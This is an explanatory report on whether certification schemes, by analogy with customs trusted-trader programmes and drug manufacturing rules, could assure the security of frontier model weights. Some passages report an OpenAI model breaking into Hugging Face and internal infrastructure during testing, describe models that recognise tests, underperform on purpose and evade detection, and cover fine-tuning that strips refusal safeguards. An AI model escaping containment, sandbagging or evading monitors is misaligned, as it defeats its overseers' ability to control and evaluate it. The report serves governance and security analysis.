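# Can certifying trusted AI developers keep frontier model weights secure?

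## Model weights, trusted traders and good manufacturing practice

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a firm meets a written standard. Customs authorities certify importers and carriers, medicines inspectors in some countries certify factories, and private auditors certify the data security of software companies. Researchers have proposed certifying frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, outlines one version in which outside auditors would examine a developer's security and an industry body would keep a public registry of the firms that passed. The asset that most needs protection is the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model.

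Whether outsiders could rely on such a certificate depends partly on AI and partly on how certification works in general. Two older kinds of scheme have long public records. In trusted-trader programmes, customs authorities vet firms and give lighter checks to those that meet security criteria. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules, which inspectors enforce, for how firms must make medicines.

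### What weights are, and why a theft is permanent

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. To answer a user, software runs the input through calculations with these numbers, so anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

Model weights are valuable to a thief because they cost far more to make than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, or network layout, but might be able to infer it from the weights. At RAND's price,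 the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Those figures are from 2024, and leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

Weights also suit certification better than most secrets do. A developer can keep them in a few guarded places, and because the file can run to terabytes, unauthorised copying is easier to spot. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file. A developer's know-how has none of these properties. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that new techniques are held in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. A certificate of weight security would not cover such leaks.

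Some developers publish their model weights on purpose, so what happens once weights are out is fairly well understood. Anyone can download these open-weight models. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues judged a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair copies it does not control.

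Safeguards also offer little protection once someone has a private copy of a model. Some are filters on the model's inputs and outputs, which a person running a private copy can leave off. Others are trained into the weights as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can remove that tendency by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Researchers are working on weights that resist this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous material withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that nobody has yet shown the deeper kinds of safeguard working at the scale of a frontier model. In the most promising result that Bengio and colleagues reported, removing harmful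 examples from the data before training resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

Stolen weights would probably be more dangerous than published ones. Closed models are more capable on average, and Bengio and colleagues noted that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push a developer towards caution. The harm from any one theft is somewhat limited because the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only several months, so the thief could soon download a comparable model for free. But during those months the stolen model is among the strongest in existence, and defenders have had the least time to prepare.

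Withdrawing a developer's certificate after a theft protects only its next model, because the stolen weights cannot be recalled. A drug company, by contrast, can recall a bad batch and protect patients who have not yet taken it.

### The steps of certification, and two schemes that use them

Certification schemes differ in detail but follow the same sequence. Someone writes a standard. A firm applies, usually with documents describing how it meets the standard. An outside body verifies the claim by reading the documents, visiting the site or testing the defences. The firm then receives a benefit, such as faster service or access to a market. The body keeps monitoring the firm and suspends or withdraws the certificate if the firm falls short. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that where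 any of the requirements, verification, enforcement or overseeing body was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common.

The main trusted-trader case is the US Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which began with seven large importers in November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September. Officials feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in cargo bound for the United States, and customs officers could not open every container. Firms that joined CTPAT would tighten security along their supply chains and face fewer examinations in return, so officers could spend more time on cargo they knew less about. Congress put the programme into law in 2006. By August 2025 it had almost 11,000 members, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

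Other countries built counterparts to CTPAT. The World Customs Organization (WCO) adopted a common framework of standards in June 2005 and introduced the authorised economic operator programme in 2007. *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) Programmes* (2025), a joint study by the International Chamber of Commerce and two intergovernmental bodies, defines an authorised economic operator as a business that customs has certified as secure, compliant and reliable across its supply chain. Joining is voluntary, and the benefits are much the same as in CTPAT: fewer inspections, less paperwork and faster clearance.

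GMP grew out of a disaster. In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York put on sale tablets of sulfathiazole, an early antibacterial drug, that were contaminated with the sedative phenobarbital. Hundreds of deaths and injuries followed. Swann (1999), in *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices*, traced the modern rules to the response of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its investigators found numerous gaps in the plant's controls and serious irregularities in the firm's attempt to recall the tablets. The agency then required detailed production controls from Winthrop and the drug's other manufacturers, and later standards for all medicines built on that approach. Formal rules came much later. *The influence of the pharmaceutical industry on the development of gonadotrophins*, a history of fertility drugs, dates the World Health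 Organization's GMP to 1968, a European inspection convention to 1970 and binding US regulation to 1978.

Under that American regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations, any drug that a firm makes in breach of GMP is legally "adulterated". FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains why the rules cover the factory as well as the tablet. Patients cannot tell by sight, smell or touch whether a medicine is sound, and laboratory tests cover only a small part of the output, perhaps 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Similarly, an AI developer's customers cannot tell from using a chatbot how well the company guards the model's weights.

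The table sets the two schemes beside the industry-led certificate that Mitch and colleagues outlined for AI.

| Step | CTPAT | GMP in the United States | Proposed AI certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Minimum criteria in twelve areas, from container seals to cybersecurity | Federal regulations on methods, facilities and controls | Security controls based on industry best practice |
| Application | Voluntary; the firm submits documents | No choice: the rules bind every drug maker | Voluntary; the firm registers its model and assesses itself |
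| Verification | Customs specialists review the papers, then validate the firm's practices | FDA staff inspect the plant | Outside audit, then review by a committee |
| Benefit | Fewer examinations and faster lanes | Lawful sale | A place in a public registry |
| Monitoring | Daily review of seizure records | Further inspections; reports of defective drugs | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, repeat audits |
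| Withdrawal | Suspension or removal | Seizure, court orders, prosecution | Suspension or decertification, made public |

The order of checks and benefits can vary. A new CTPAT member conditionally qualifies for benefits when it joins, before officials carry out validation, which checks that the firm does what its application says. The consequences of failure vary more. A trader that loses its status can still trade, but more slowly, whereas federal officials may seize the stock of a drug maker in serious breach.

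### Two meanings of "reliably assure"

A person who asks whether certification reliably assures security may mean either of two questions, which can have different answers. One is whether firms behave better because the scheme exists. The other is whether a firm's certificate gives outsiders good grounds to think the firm is sound.

A certification scheme can make firms more secure without showing which ones are secure, or show which ones are secure without improving any of them. Suppose 100 firms apply for a security certificate and 20 are already secure. Preparing for the audit leads another 40 to fix their weaknesses, and the auditor passes all 100. The scheme has tripled the number of secure firms, but 40% of certified firms are still insecure, and the certificate doesn't help an outsider tell which. If instead no firm fixes anything and the auditor passes only the original 20, each certificate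 is excellent evidence that a firm is secure, but the scheme hasn't improved any firm's security.

A government deciding whether to set up a certification scheme mostly needs to know whether it would make developers more secure, while a customer or insurer needs to know whether certification is evidence that a particular developer can be trusted. These questions call for different data. The effect of a voluntary scheme is hard to measure because careful firms are more likely to join. If members of a trusted-trader programme have fewer smuggling cases than other firms, membership may be a useful signal even if joining did not reduce smuggling.

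Compliance with a standard is also different from quality or security. FDA says that "adulterated" does not necessarily mean something is wrong with a drug, only that the firm made it under conditions that broke the rules. Conversely, an AI developer could meet every requirement of a weak standard and still fail to keep its weights secure.

Two failures, checkbox compliance and capture, widen that gap. Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of a standard, often on paper, without achieving its purpose. For example, CTPAT's criteria require written procedures for granting, changing and removing identification badges, but a firm can write these procedures and still let former employees keep their badges. Capture occurs when an auditor's or regulator's judgement shifts toward the interests of the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an auditor may want next year's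 contract and a regulator may depend on the industry for technical knowledge. Similar pressure can affect the standard itself. Mitch and colleagues expected that an industry-led AI scheme would probably settle on more lenient requirements to avoid discouraging firms from joining.

### Where the comparisons are weak

Customs and medicines regulators oversee thousands of firms and see violations all the time. GAO counted about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain over fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about 1% of them involving CTPAT members. Counterfeit goods and drugs made up about two-thirds of the total. With that many incidents, an auditor can compare types of firm or one year with another. There are few frontier developers and even fewer known thefts of model weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier pointed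 to one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible, since a leak need not involve a break-in, but together they cover very few incidents.

Some thefts of model weights may also go unrecorded, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the developer may never notice. Customs data have a milder form of this problem, since they omit smugglers who get through.

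The customs comparison fails on incentives, because traders join CTPAT to reduce delays from border inspections and AI developers face no comparable delays. Mitch and colleagues thought the main incentive to join an industry-led scheme would be to avoid the reputational damage of staying out, and they considered that incentive weak. Customs is the closer match on threats, since smugglers, like weight thieves, look for weak points and may recruit insiders. The 2025 edition of the WCO framework added provisions on insider threats.

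GMP has the compulsory inspections that CTPAT lacks, but it guards mainly against errors such as contamination, mix-ups and badly kept equipment. An intelligence service, unlike these errors, can adapt to the controls. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. Certifying weights as "secure" without naming an attacker would therefore overstate their protection, which is why RAND's five security levels rank protection by the attacker it should withstand.

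Because there are only a handful of AI developers, an inspectorate could keep people on site at each of them all year. CTPAT had 157 staff in mid-2025, or roughly one for every 70 members, and no official with that caseload can know a firm well. On-site inspectors would see far more than a customs specialist does, but the same few inspectors would be dealing with the same few companies year after year, which makes regulatory capture easy.

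## What a certificate of weight security would have to cover

An inspector stationed at an AI developer still needs a standard to check the company against. For model weights, the closest available is the five-level scale in RAND's 2024 report, which draws on a study of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. The report offers the scale as a guide for security teams and says it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but a certificate could still borrow its structure.

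### RAND's five security levels

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has every control from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Some of the controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at random across the internet | Multi-factor login, basic staff training, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
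| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, tests of employees' integrity, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

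The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal for a certificate because RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could legitimately hold an SL2 certificate even if a disgruntled engineer could copy the weights.

Even an accurate certificate would not establish how likely a theft is. RAND defined SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the corresponding class of attacker, but it did not quantify "likely" and warned that the risk grows with the number of attempts. If a system stopped 95% of attempts by some class of attacker, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be about 64%. The problem is worst at the upper levels, because the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to thwart, though not all against one company.

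SL5 was out of reach in 2024, but work has since begun on a standard for it. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers requirements that a company must plan for years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases. It draws on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Later revisions are meant to add the detailed mapping from military baselines. An auditor could not certify a company at SL5 using the first revision alone, because it omits many controls that SL5 needs.

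### The attacks to count

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are attacking AI software, eavesdropping, breaking in physically, compromising suppliers, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems.

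Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because each category can offer a separate path to the weights. A breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years. An audit limited to LastPass's own servers would probably have missed that computer.

A certificate would also have to state where it applies. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the developer's internal use, its public-facing service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. A developer might guard its training cluster well and leave the same weights more exposed in the data centres that serve customers.

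Experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require, but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A certificate would therefore be most reliable as evidence of security against the weakest attackers. An auditor could confirm that a company has every control on the SL4 list, but specialists would still dispute whether those controls stop a state hacking group.

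### What OpenAI says about its weights

RAND observed in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies often named the attackers the developers meant to keep out but did not yet include concrete security plans. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists security measures but does not name a RAND level or a class of attacker. OpenAI published the framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

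According to the framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. Several of these measures resemble RAND's SL3 controls, but SL3 requires every control on its list. OpenAI calls its own list non-exhaustive and leaves out details such as how many people have access. The description is therefore not enough to show whether OpenAI meets SL3 or could stop a criminal syndicate.

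Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's security controls. OpenAI reports ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, both of which cover general data security. It also reports red teaming and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The framework does not give the results of these tests or separate the work of outside testers from that of OpenAI's staff. It also does not specify which attacker the examiners had in mind or whether they reached the weights.

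Specialists are not much better informed. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five-level scheme to technical know-how and listed 44 ways to steal it. RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is mainly about models that misbehave or get out of their test environments, rather than weight theft. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), described the main measures. OpenAI trains its most advanced models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. Training offline should also hamper thieves, who can't reach the system directly from the internet. But halting a model doesn't stop an employee or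 a supplier from copying its weights.

### Three ways to write the standard

Anyone turning RAND's levels into a standard would have to decide how much freedom to leave the developer. Mitch and colleagues found three styles in the American security regimes they studied:

- A **prescriptive** standard specifies the controls and how to apply them.
- An **outcome-based** standard sets an objective and lets the firm choose the means.
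- A **risk-informed** standard matches the requirements to the threats each firm faces.

Many regimes mix these styles. The US chemical-security programme applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and it let those sites choose how to meet 18 security objectives. Under CTPAT, according to GAO, sea carriers on high-risk routes must undergo outside security audits at least five times a year. But CTPAT's rule for cargo sites allows any type of barrier or deterrent that keeps intruders out.

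Mitch and colleagues found that prescriptive rules made firms more consistent and enforcement easier. One security manager told them that the rules for classified contracts were easier to follow because they left little to interpret. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and a common complaint was that they encourage checkbox compliance. For example, a rule requiring a fence may suit a chemical plant but not a university laboratory on an open campus, where controlling entry to the building would improve security more.

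Outcome-based and risk-informed standards handle the campus better and let firms adopt new defences. They also let a firm spend too little on security, so someone has to review each firm's plan, and auditors disagree about how much security is enough. Small health-care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that US law required. This evidence comes from case studies and interviews, which show how each type of standard can fail but not how often.

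Some of these drawbacks would matter less in AI, because frontier developers can afford security specialists and an overseer responsible for only a handful of companies can read every plan closely. The auditor's judgement would still be a weak point.

A prescriptive rule on insider access might let no more than 30 people have access to the weights and require a second person to approve each session. An auditor could check this quickly by counting accounts and reading logs. But some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless access fell to perhaps the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer could also pass the audit even if an administrator could reach the weights through a backup system, or if two colleagues approved each other's requests without checking them.

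An outcome-based rule might require that no employee acting alone can remove more than 1% of the weight file before the company stops them. A developer could meet it by giving few people access, or by putting many people behind software that never exposes the whole file. The developer could also cap how fast data leaves the system. At 1 gigabyte a day, a two-terabyte file would take more than five years to copy. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. To check compliance, an auditor would have to try to steal the file. A failed attempt would show only that the methods the auditor tried did not work.

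A risk-informed rule would require the developer to assess who might steal the weights, set controls in proportion to the risk, and revise them as the threat changed. A company whose new model was unusually dangerous could then tighten access before anyone rewrote the standard. But the rule depends on the company's own estimate, which can be badly wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

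A certificate would probably need all three styles. Fixed rules could set a minimum, such as logs and a second approval for every session. An outside team could then try to steal the weights, and the risk assessment would determine how skilled and well funded that team needs to be.

The Hugging Face case also exposes a gap in any rule that counts people, because a cap of 30 people with access would not limit the AI agents working inside the company. In that incident, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, according to *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper from October 2026. The insiders RAND considered in 2024 were human, but by May 2026 OpenAI's framework listed sandboxing models (running them in a closed environment) among its measures against insider threats.

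### How standards go out of date

AI agents became a plausible insider threat within about two years of RAND's report, and older schemes have seldom revised their standards that quickly. The law that governs CTPAT requires customs to review the programme's minimum criteria every year, but the first update came in 2020, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. Some reviews may rightly end without a change, but that is harder to argue for the chemical-security programme. An independent review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the government had not reviewed or updated that programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some of the firms the programme covered found the standards no longer relevant to them.

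Letting industry write the standards may bring faster updates, but it may also leave gaps. Another review that Mitch and colleagues cite found that the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices a leading standards body recommended.

AI companies' own rules have gone out of date much faster. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Constantin reported that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Most of the text dated from December 2023, so it had lasted 32 months. OpenAI knew what models it was developing, and an outside body writing such rules would have had less warning.

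Attackers' tools are also changing quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

RAND's levels are sensitive to this kind of change because they depend on which attackers can carry out each attack. RAND scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and placed the matching defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for anyone below the SL4 class, so defences against them begin at SL4 or SL5. If AI enabled a criminal gang to carry out one of those eight, the defence would belong in SL3. A company with an SL3 certificate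 would then fall short of the level's definition without having changed anything.

Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI's October paper described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence, and urged governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. But a company benefits only if it uses the new tools, and a checklist from 2024 would not require it to.

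Even a yearly review looks too slow. OpenAI has promised to reassess its governance framework at least every 12 months, but it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold about three months after publishing the framework. Reviews triggered by events, such as a jump in capability or a serious incident, would keep up better. OpenAI lists both among the factors it considers.

Some requirements cannot change that often, because a company may need years to build a secure data centre. A standard could keep its rules for buildings and hardware stable and revise the rest frequently. Each certificate would need to state its expiry date and the version of the standard the auditor used. Otherwise a customer could not tell whether "SL3" meant protection against the criminals of 2024 or of 2026.

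### Whether safety practices can be certified too

A certificate could also cover safety practices, meaning how a developer tests and controls what its models do. Some of these practices are as easy to audit as security controls. As Constantin described it, OpenAI's new monitoring samples every token, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses about 20% more computing. An auditor could confirm that the system was on during every training run that required it, then plant a test case and time the alarm. The auditor could time the 35-second halt just as easily.

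Certifying that a model is safe is much harder. OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into tiers by how dangerous their abilities are, but the company calls its work on harmful manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or techniques may bring out more. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is ultimately a "holistic judgment". Two competent auditors could disagree about the same results, and no accepted test would settle the disagreement.

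Unlike a lock, the model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In the lowest of OpenAI's three loss-of-control tiers, a model can recognise a test if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. In the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Passing a test would therefore be the weakest evidence of safety for the models that most need testing.

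Security experts also disagree about what works, but they can draw on a long record of real attacks, while safety researchers have far less evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers work towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An auditor today could certify that a developer had written a safety case and followed its procedures, but could not reliably certify that the case's conclusion was correct.

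## Lighter checks for certified traders, and their record of violations

Certifying that a firm has a written plan is easier than certifying that the plan works, and for years CTPAT gave firms benefits based on their written plans. Those benefits also make the programme hard to evaluate, because officials examine members' cargo less often and find many violations through such examinations. Giving certified AI developers lighter oversight would create the same problem.

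### How a firm joins CTPAT

A firm that wants to join sends a security profile to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs the programme. The profile describes how the firm meets the minimum criteria for its type of business, and a CBP specialist checks it against those criteria. CBP also looks up the firm's compliance with customs law and any past violations.

A firm that passes enters Tier 1 and is conditionally entitled to benefits. It reaches Tier 2 after validation, which involves a visit from a specialist. Under the law, CBP is to validate the firm within a year where practicable, and to revalidate it at least every four years. Tier 3 is for firms whose practices exceed the minimum.

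CBP's Automated Targeting System uses a set of rules to give each arriving shipment a risk score, and officers use the score to choose which cargo to examine. The main benefit of membership is that CBP may lower the score of a member's shipments as its tier rises. In an invented example, officers examine everything that scores above 80, and a container from an unfamiliar factory scores 90. If the importer's tier takes off 15 points, the container probably goes through unopened. An officer can still examine it for any reason, so membership makes an examination less likely but doesn't rule one out.

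Members can also use faster lanes at land borders and seaports. Under 19 agreements covering 45 countries, foreign customs authorities give them lighter inspections too.

### Benefits first, validation later

CBP was much less careful in the programme's early years. According to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005), CBP at first granted benefits as soon as a firm applied, without reading its paperwork. In February 2004 it started reviewing the profile and vetting importers before granting benefits, but it still didn't wait for validation.

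Membership was growing faster than CBP could validate members. About 1,700 firms belonged in January 2003 and 7,312 in November 2004. By then CBP had only about 40 specialists and had validated 409 of roughly 4,200 certified members, or about 10%. Buxbaum's *Audits, hearings raise doubts about benefits of C-TPAT, CSI* reported that the figure had reached 11% by the time of a Senate hearing in May 2005. Senator Norm Coleman, who chaired the hearing, said that 94% of the importers then receiving "seven times fewer inspections" had not had a CBP officer validate their security in person.

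Validation was not very demanding. GAO found that CBP and the member agreed on what the specialist would review and which sites to visit, and that the specialist checked only a few of the measures in the profile. CBP had no minimum standard for a validation. It discouraged specialists from using a set checklist because it did not want to appear to be conducting an audit.

Few applicants failed to get in. About 20% of applications had shortcomings at first, but CBP said it would help those firms fix their profiles rather than reject them. This may well have improved some firms' security, but it also meant that outsiders could infer little from membership about which firms had been secure when they applied.

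CBP had fixed some of this by GAO's next audit, in April 2008. It had validated 79% of certified members, written minimum criteria for nine of the ten types of business, and tied importers' benefits to tiers. But the electronic form that specialists used for validations filled in "no" by default, so a reader could not tell whether the specialist had found a security measure missing or had skipped the question.

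CBP also still had no measure of how much security the programme had added, although it measured the flow of trade. GAO had asked for outcome measures in 2003 and 2005, and asked again in 2008. In January 2026 GAO was still recommending a plan with outcome-based goals, which the law has required since 2006. CBP had not published a strategic plan for CTPAT since November 2004.

As of 2017, CBP could not establish whether members were getting their benefits. It had been compiling examination rates and processing times for members and non-members since 2012, but GAO concluded that the data were too unreliable to use. A separate records system, updated in August 2015, had wrongly changed the dates of some members' certifications and security profiles, so staff had to check by hand which firms were due for validation. CBP repaired these systems, and GAO had closed both of its recommendations by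 2019. For several years, though, CBP had no reliable measure of how much less often it examined members' cargo, and without one, nobody can interpret how rarely it caught members committing violations.

### What the 1% figure leaves out

GAO linked 1% of cargo incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (October 2019 to September 2024) to CTPAT members, an estimated 2,200 of about 215,000. These incidents involved 480 firms, about 4% of the membership. Members accounted for over 51% of imports by value in 2023, so 1% looks like a very clean record.

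Much of that impression comes from parcels handled by express carriers, which deliver door to door on an advertised timetable and accounted for 81% of all incidents. GAO's breakdown of members has no express category, so it does not show how many of the members' incidents involved express parcels. If none did, members were involved in 2,200 of the remaining 41,000 incidents, or about 5%.

That is still low for firms that bring in half of all imports. Taking GAO's totals at face value, non-members had roughly 100 times as many incidents per dollar of imports as members. Without express incidents, the ratio falls to about 18, assuming express parcels account for little of the value of imports. But import value is a poor measure of how many chances firms have to break the law. A single container of electronics may be worth more than thousands of parcels, any of which could hold a counterfeit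 watch.

CBP also counted members' incidents differently from everyone else's. Counterfeits made up 39% of all incidents, yet CBP's log of members' incidents contained only two intellectual-property cases in the four years before fiscal 2024, and 374 in 2024. CBP officials explained that the programme had begun recording small trademark seizures and incidents involving chemicals used to make fentanyl around then. Members' recorded incidents rose fourfold in a year, but without the intellectual-property and "other" categories they rose by 30%, from 229 to 298.

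The table works out members' share in several ways from GAO's counts. The categories overlap, so the shares are rough.

| Comparison | Members' incidents | All incidents | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents, fiscal 2020–24 | 2,200 | 215,000 | 1% |
| Without express carriers, if no member incident was express | 2,200 | 41,000 | 5% |
| Drugs and medicines | 1,298 | 63,372 | 2% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 245 | 37,873 | 0.6% |
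| Fiscal 2024 | 1,043 | 45,227 | 2.3% |
| Air carriers | 888 | 21,636 | 4% |
| Sea carriers | 654 | 10,696 | 6% |
| Rail carriers | 208 | 323 | 64% |

The rail figure probably isn't cause for alarm. If a few large railways carry most cross-border rail freight and all of them belong to CTPAT, members will be involved in most rail incidents however careful they are. The two counts also cover different incidents. CBP's main database records only those in which officers seized something, while the members' log includes people found entering the country illegally, some of them on trains. GAO did not report how much of the air, sea or rail traffic members carried, which one would need to know to judge any of the shares.

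Other flaws in the data could make the count of incidents too low or too high. The log leaves out incidents that CBP's field offices identified and those that members reported themselves. The programme's acting director thought self-reports were uncommon, but officials could not say how many there were. But staff make a separate entry for each member involved in an incident, so they may have counted some incidents several times. They also list every member involved before working out which was at fault, so a shipping line may appear in the log because a customer hid drugs in a container.

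GAO did not report what proportion of non-members had an incident, so an outsider can't use the 4% figure to tell whether a member is less likely to have one than a firm outside the programme. The average also obscures how unevenly incidents were spread. Two-thirds of the 480 members had one incident each, which leaves the other 160 with an average of roughly a dozen.

### Why a clean record does not show that certification worked

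Even perfect counts would not show whether joining CTPAT made a firm more secure, because careful firms are more likely to join. A firm that already screens its staff and seals its containers spends less to qualify. CBP strengthens this effect by checking applicants for past violations, and in 2005 most of the members it had vetted had favourable or neutral histories.

According to research for the US Department of Transportation, which GAO cited in 2005, importers that own and run their whole supply route suffer fewer security breaches than importers that hire others to move their goods. If such firms are also more likely to join CTPAT, some of its good record is due to how they organise their business.

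Membership could still be a useful signal despite this kind of selection. Lighter inspection is a worse problem because it also distorts the signal. Suppose members and non-members each send a million shipments, and one in every thousand contains contraband. Officers examine 7% of non-members' shipments and 1% of members', and find all the contraband in the shipments they examine. They catch 70 shipments from non-members and 10 from members, so members appear seven times cleaner even though both groups ship contraband at the same rate.

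Coleman's "seven times fewer inspections" is more than twenty years old and applied to importers, so it can't be used to correct the recent figures, but it gives a sense of scale. If the same ratio still held, and discoveries rose in proportion to examinations, adjusting for it would shrink the 18-fold gap per dollar to between two- and threefold. However, officers pick cargo that looks suspicious rather than choosing at random, so they may find much of the contraband among members' shipments despite opening fewer of them.

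CBP could avoid this problem with random inspections. Officials told GAO in 2005 that every shipment entering the country was subject to them. If officers randomly inspected members' and non-members' shipments at the same rate and recorded what they found, the comparison would no longer depend on the risk score. It would show whether violations were less common in members' shipments, but not whether membership was the reason.

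To find out whether certification affected violations, a researcher would have to follow firms over time. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in violations among firms that became certified and subtracts the change over the same period among similar firms that did not. If violations fell by 30% among newly certified firms and by 25% among the others, certification could account for only about five percentage points of the drop. The method fails if firms join just as they are improving for some other reason.

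Economists have made this kind of comparison for trusted-trader schemes, but to measure effects on trade. *Trust No One* (2016) applied difference-in-differences to detailed records of Mexican firms. *Analyzing the Impact of the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) Program in Indonesia* (Irfan, 2024) used the same method and found that certification substantially increased firms' imports. *VIP Pass to Markets* (Emlinger and Guimbard, 2024) found that certified French firms traded more, but only with countries that imposed non-tariff measures such as product standards.

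The Indonesian and French results suggest that the benefits are real, which matters because a firm has little reason to improve its security for a benefit it never receives. The results don't show whether the firms then broke fewer rules. Customs authorities hold records of violations for both certified and uncertified firms, so researchers could repeat the analysis with seizures instead of sales.

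### The European evidence

The European Union's programme for authorised economic operators covers more trade than CTPAT. It had 18,210 members at the end of 2022, and members took part in 74% of EU imports and 83% of exports in 2020. The European Court of Auditors' *Opérateurs économiques agréés* (2023) examined how the European Commission and five member states ran the programme.

The auditors concluded overall that the programme makes legitimate trade easier and the supply chain more secure. All five countries had suitable procedures for admitting firms, and the auditors found no major problem in the 25 applications they reviewed. They also wrote that authorised firms commit markedly fewer infringements than others, but gave no figures comparing the two groups.

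The auditors also found that the EU does not adequately measure the programme's performance, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about security. Countries supply data voluntarily, and no indicator about authorised firms had data from every country. The indicators include these firms' share of trade and how often customs checks them. A country could score well on both even if the programme had prevented no violations. The European Commission accepted the auditors' recommendation to improve the measures.

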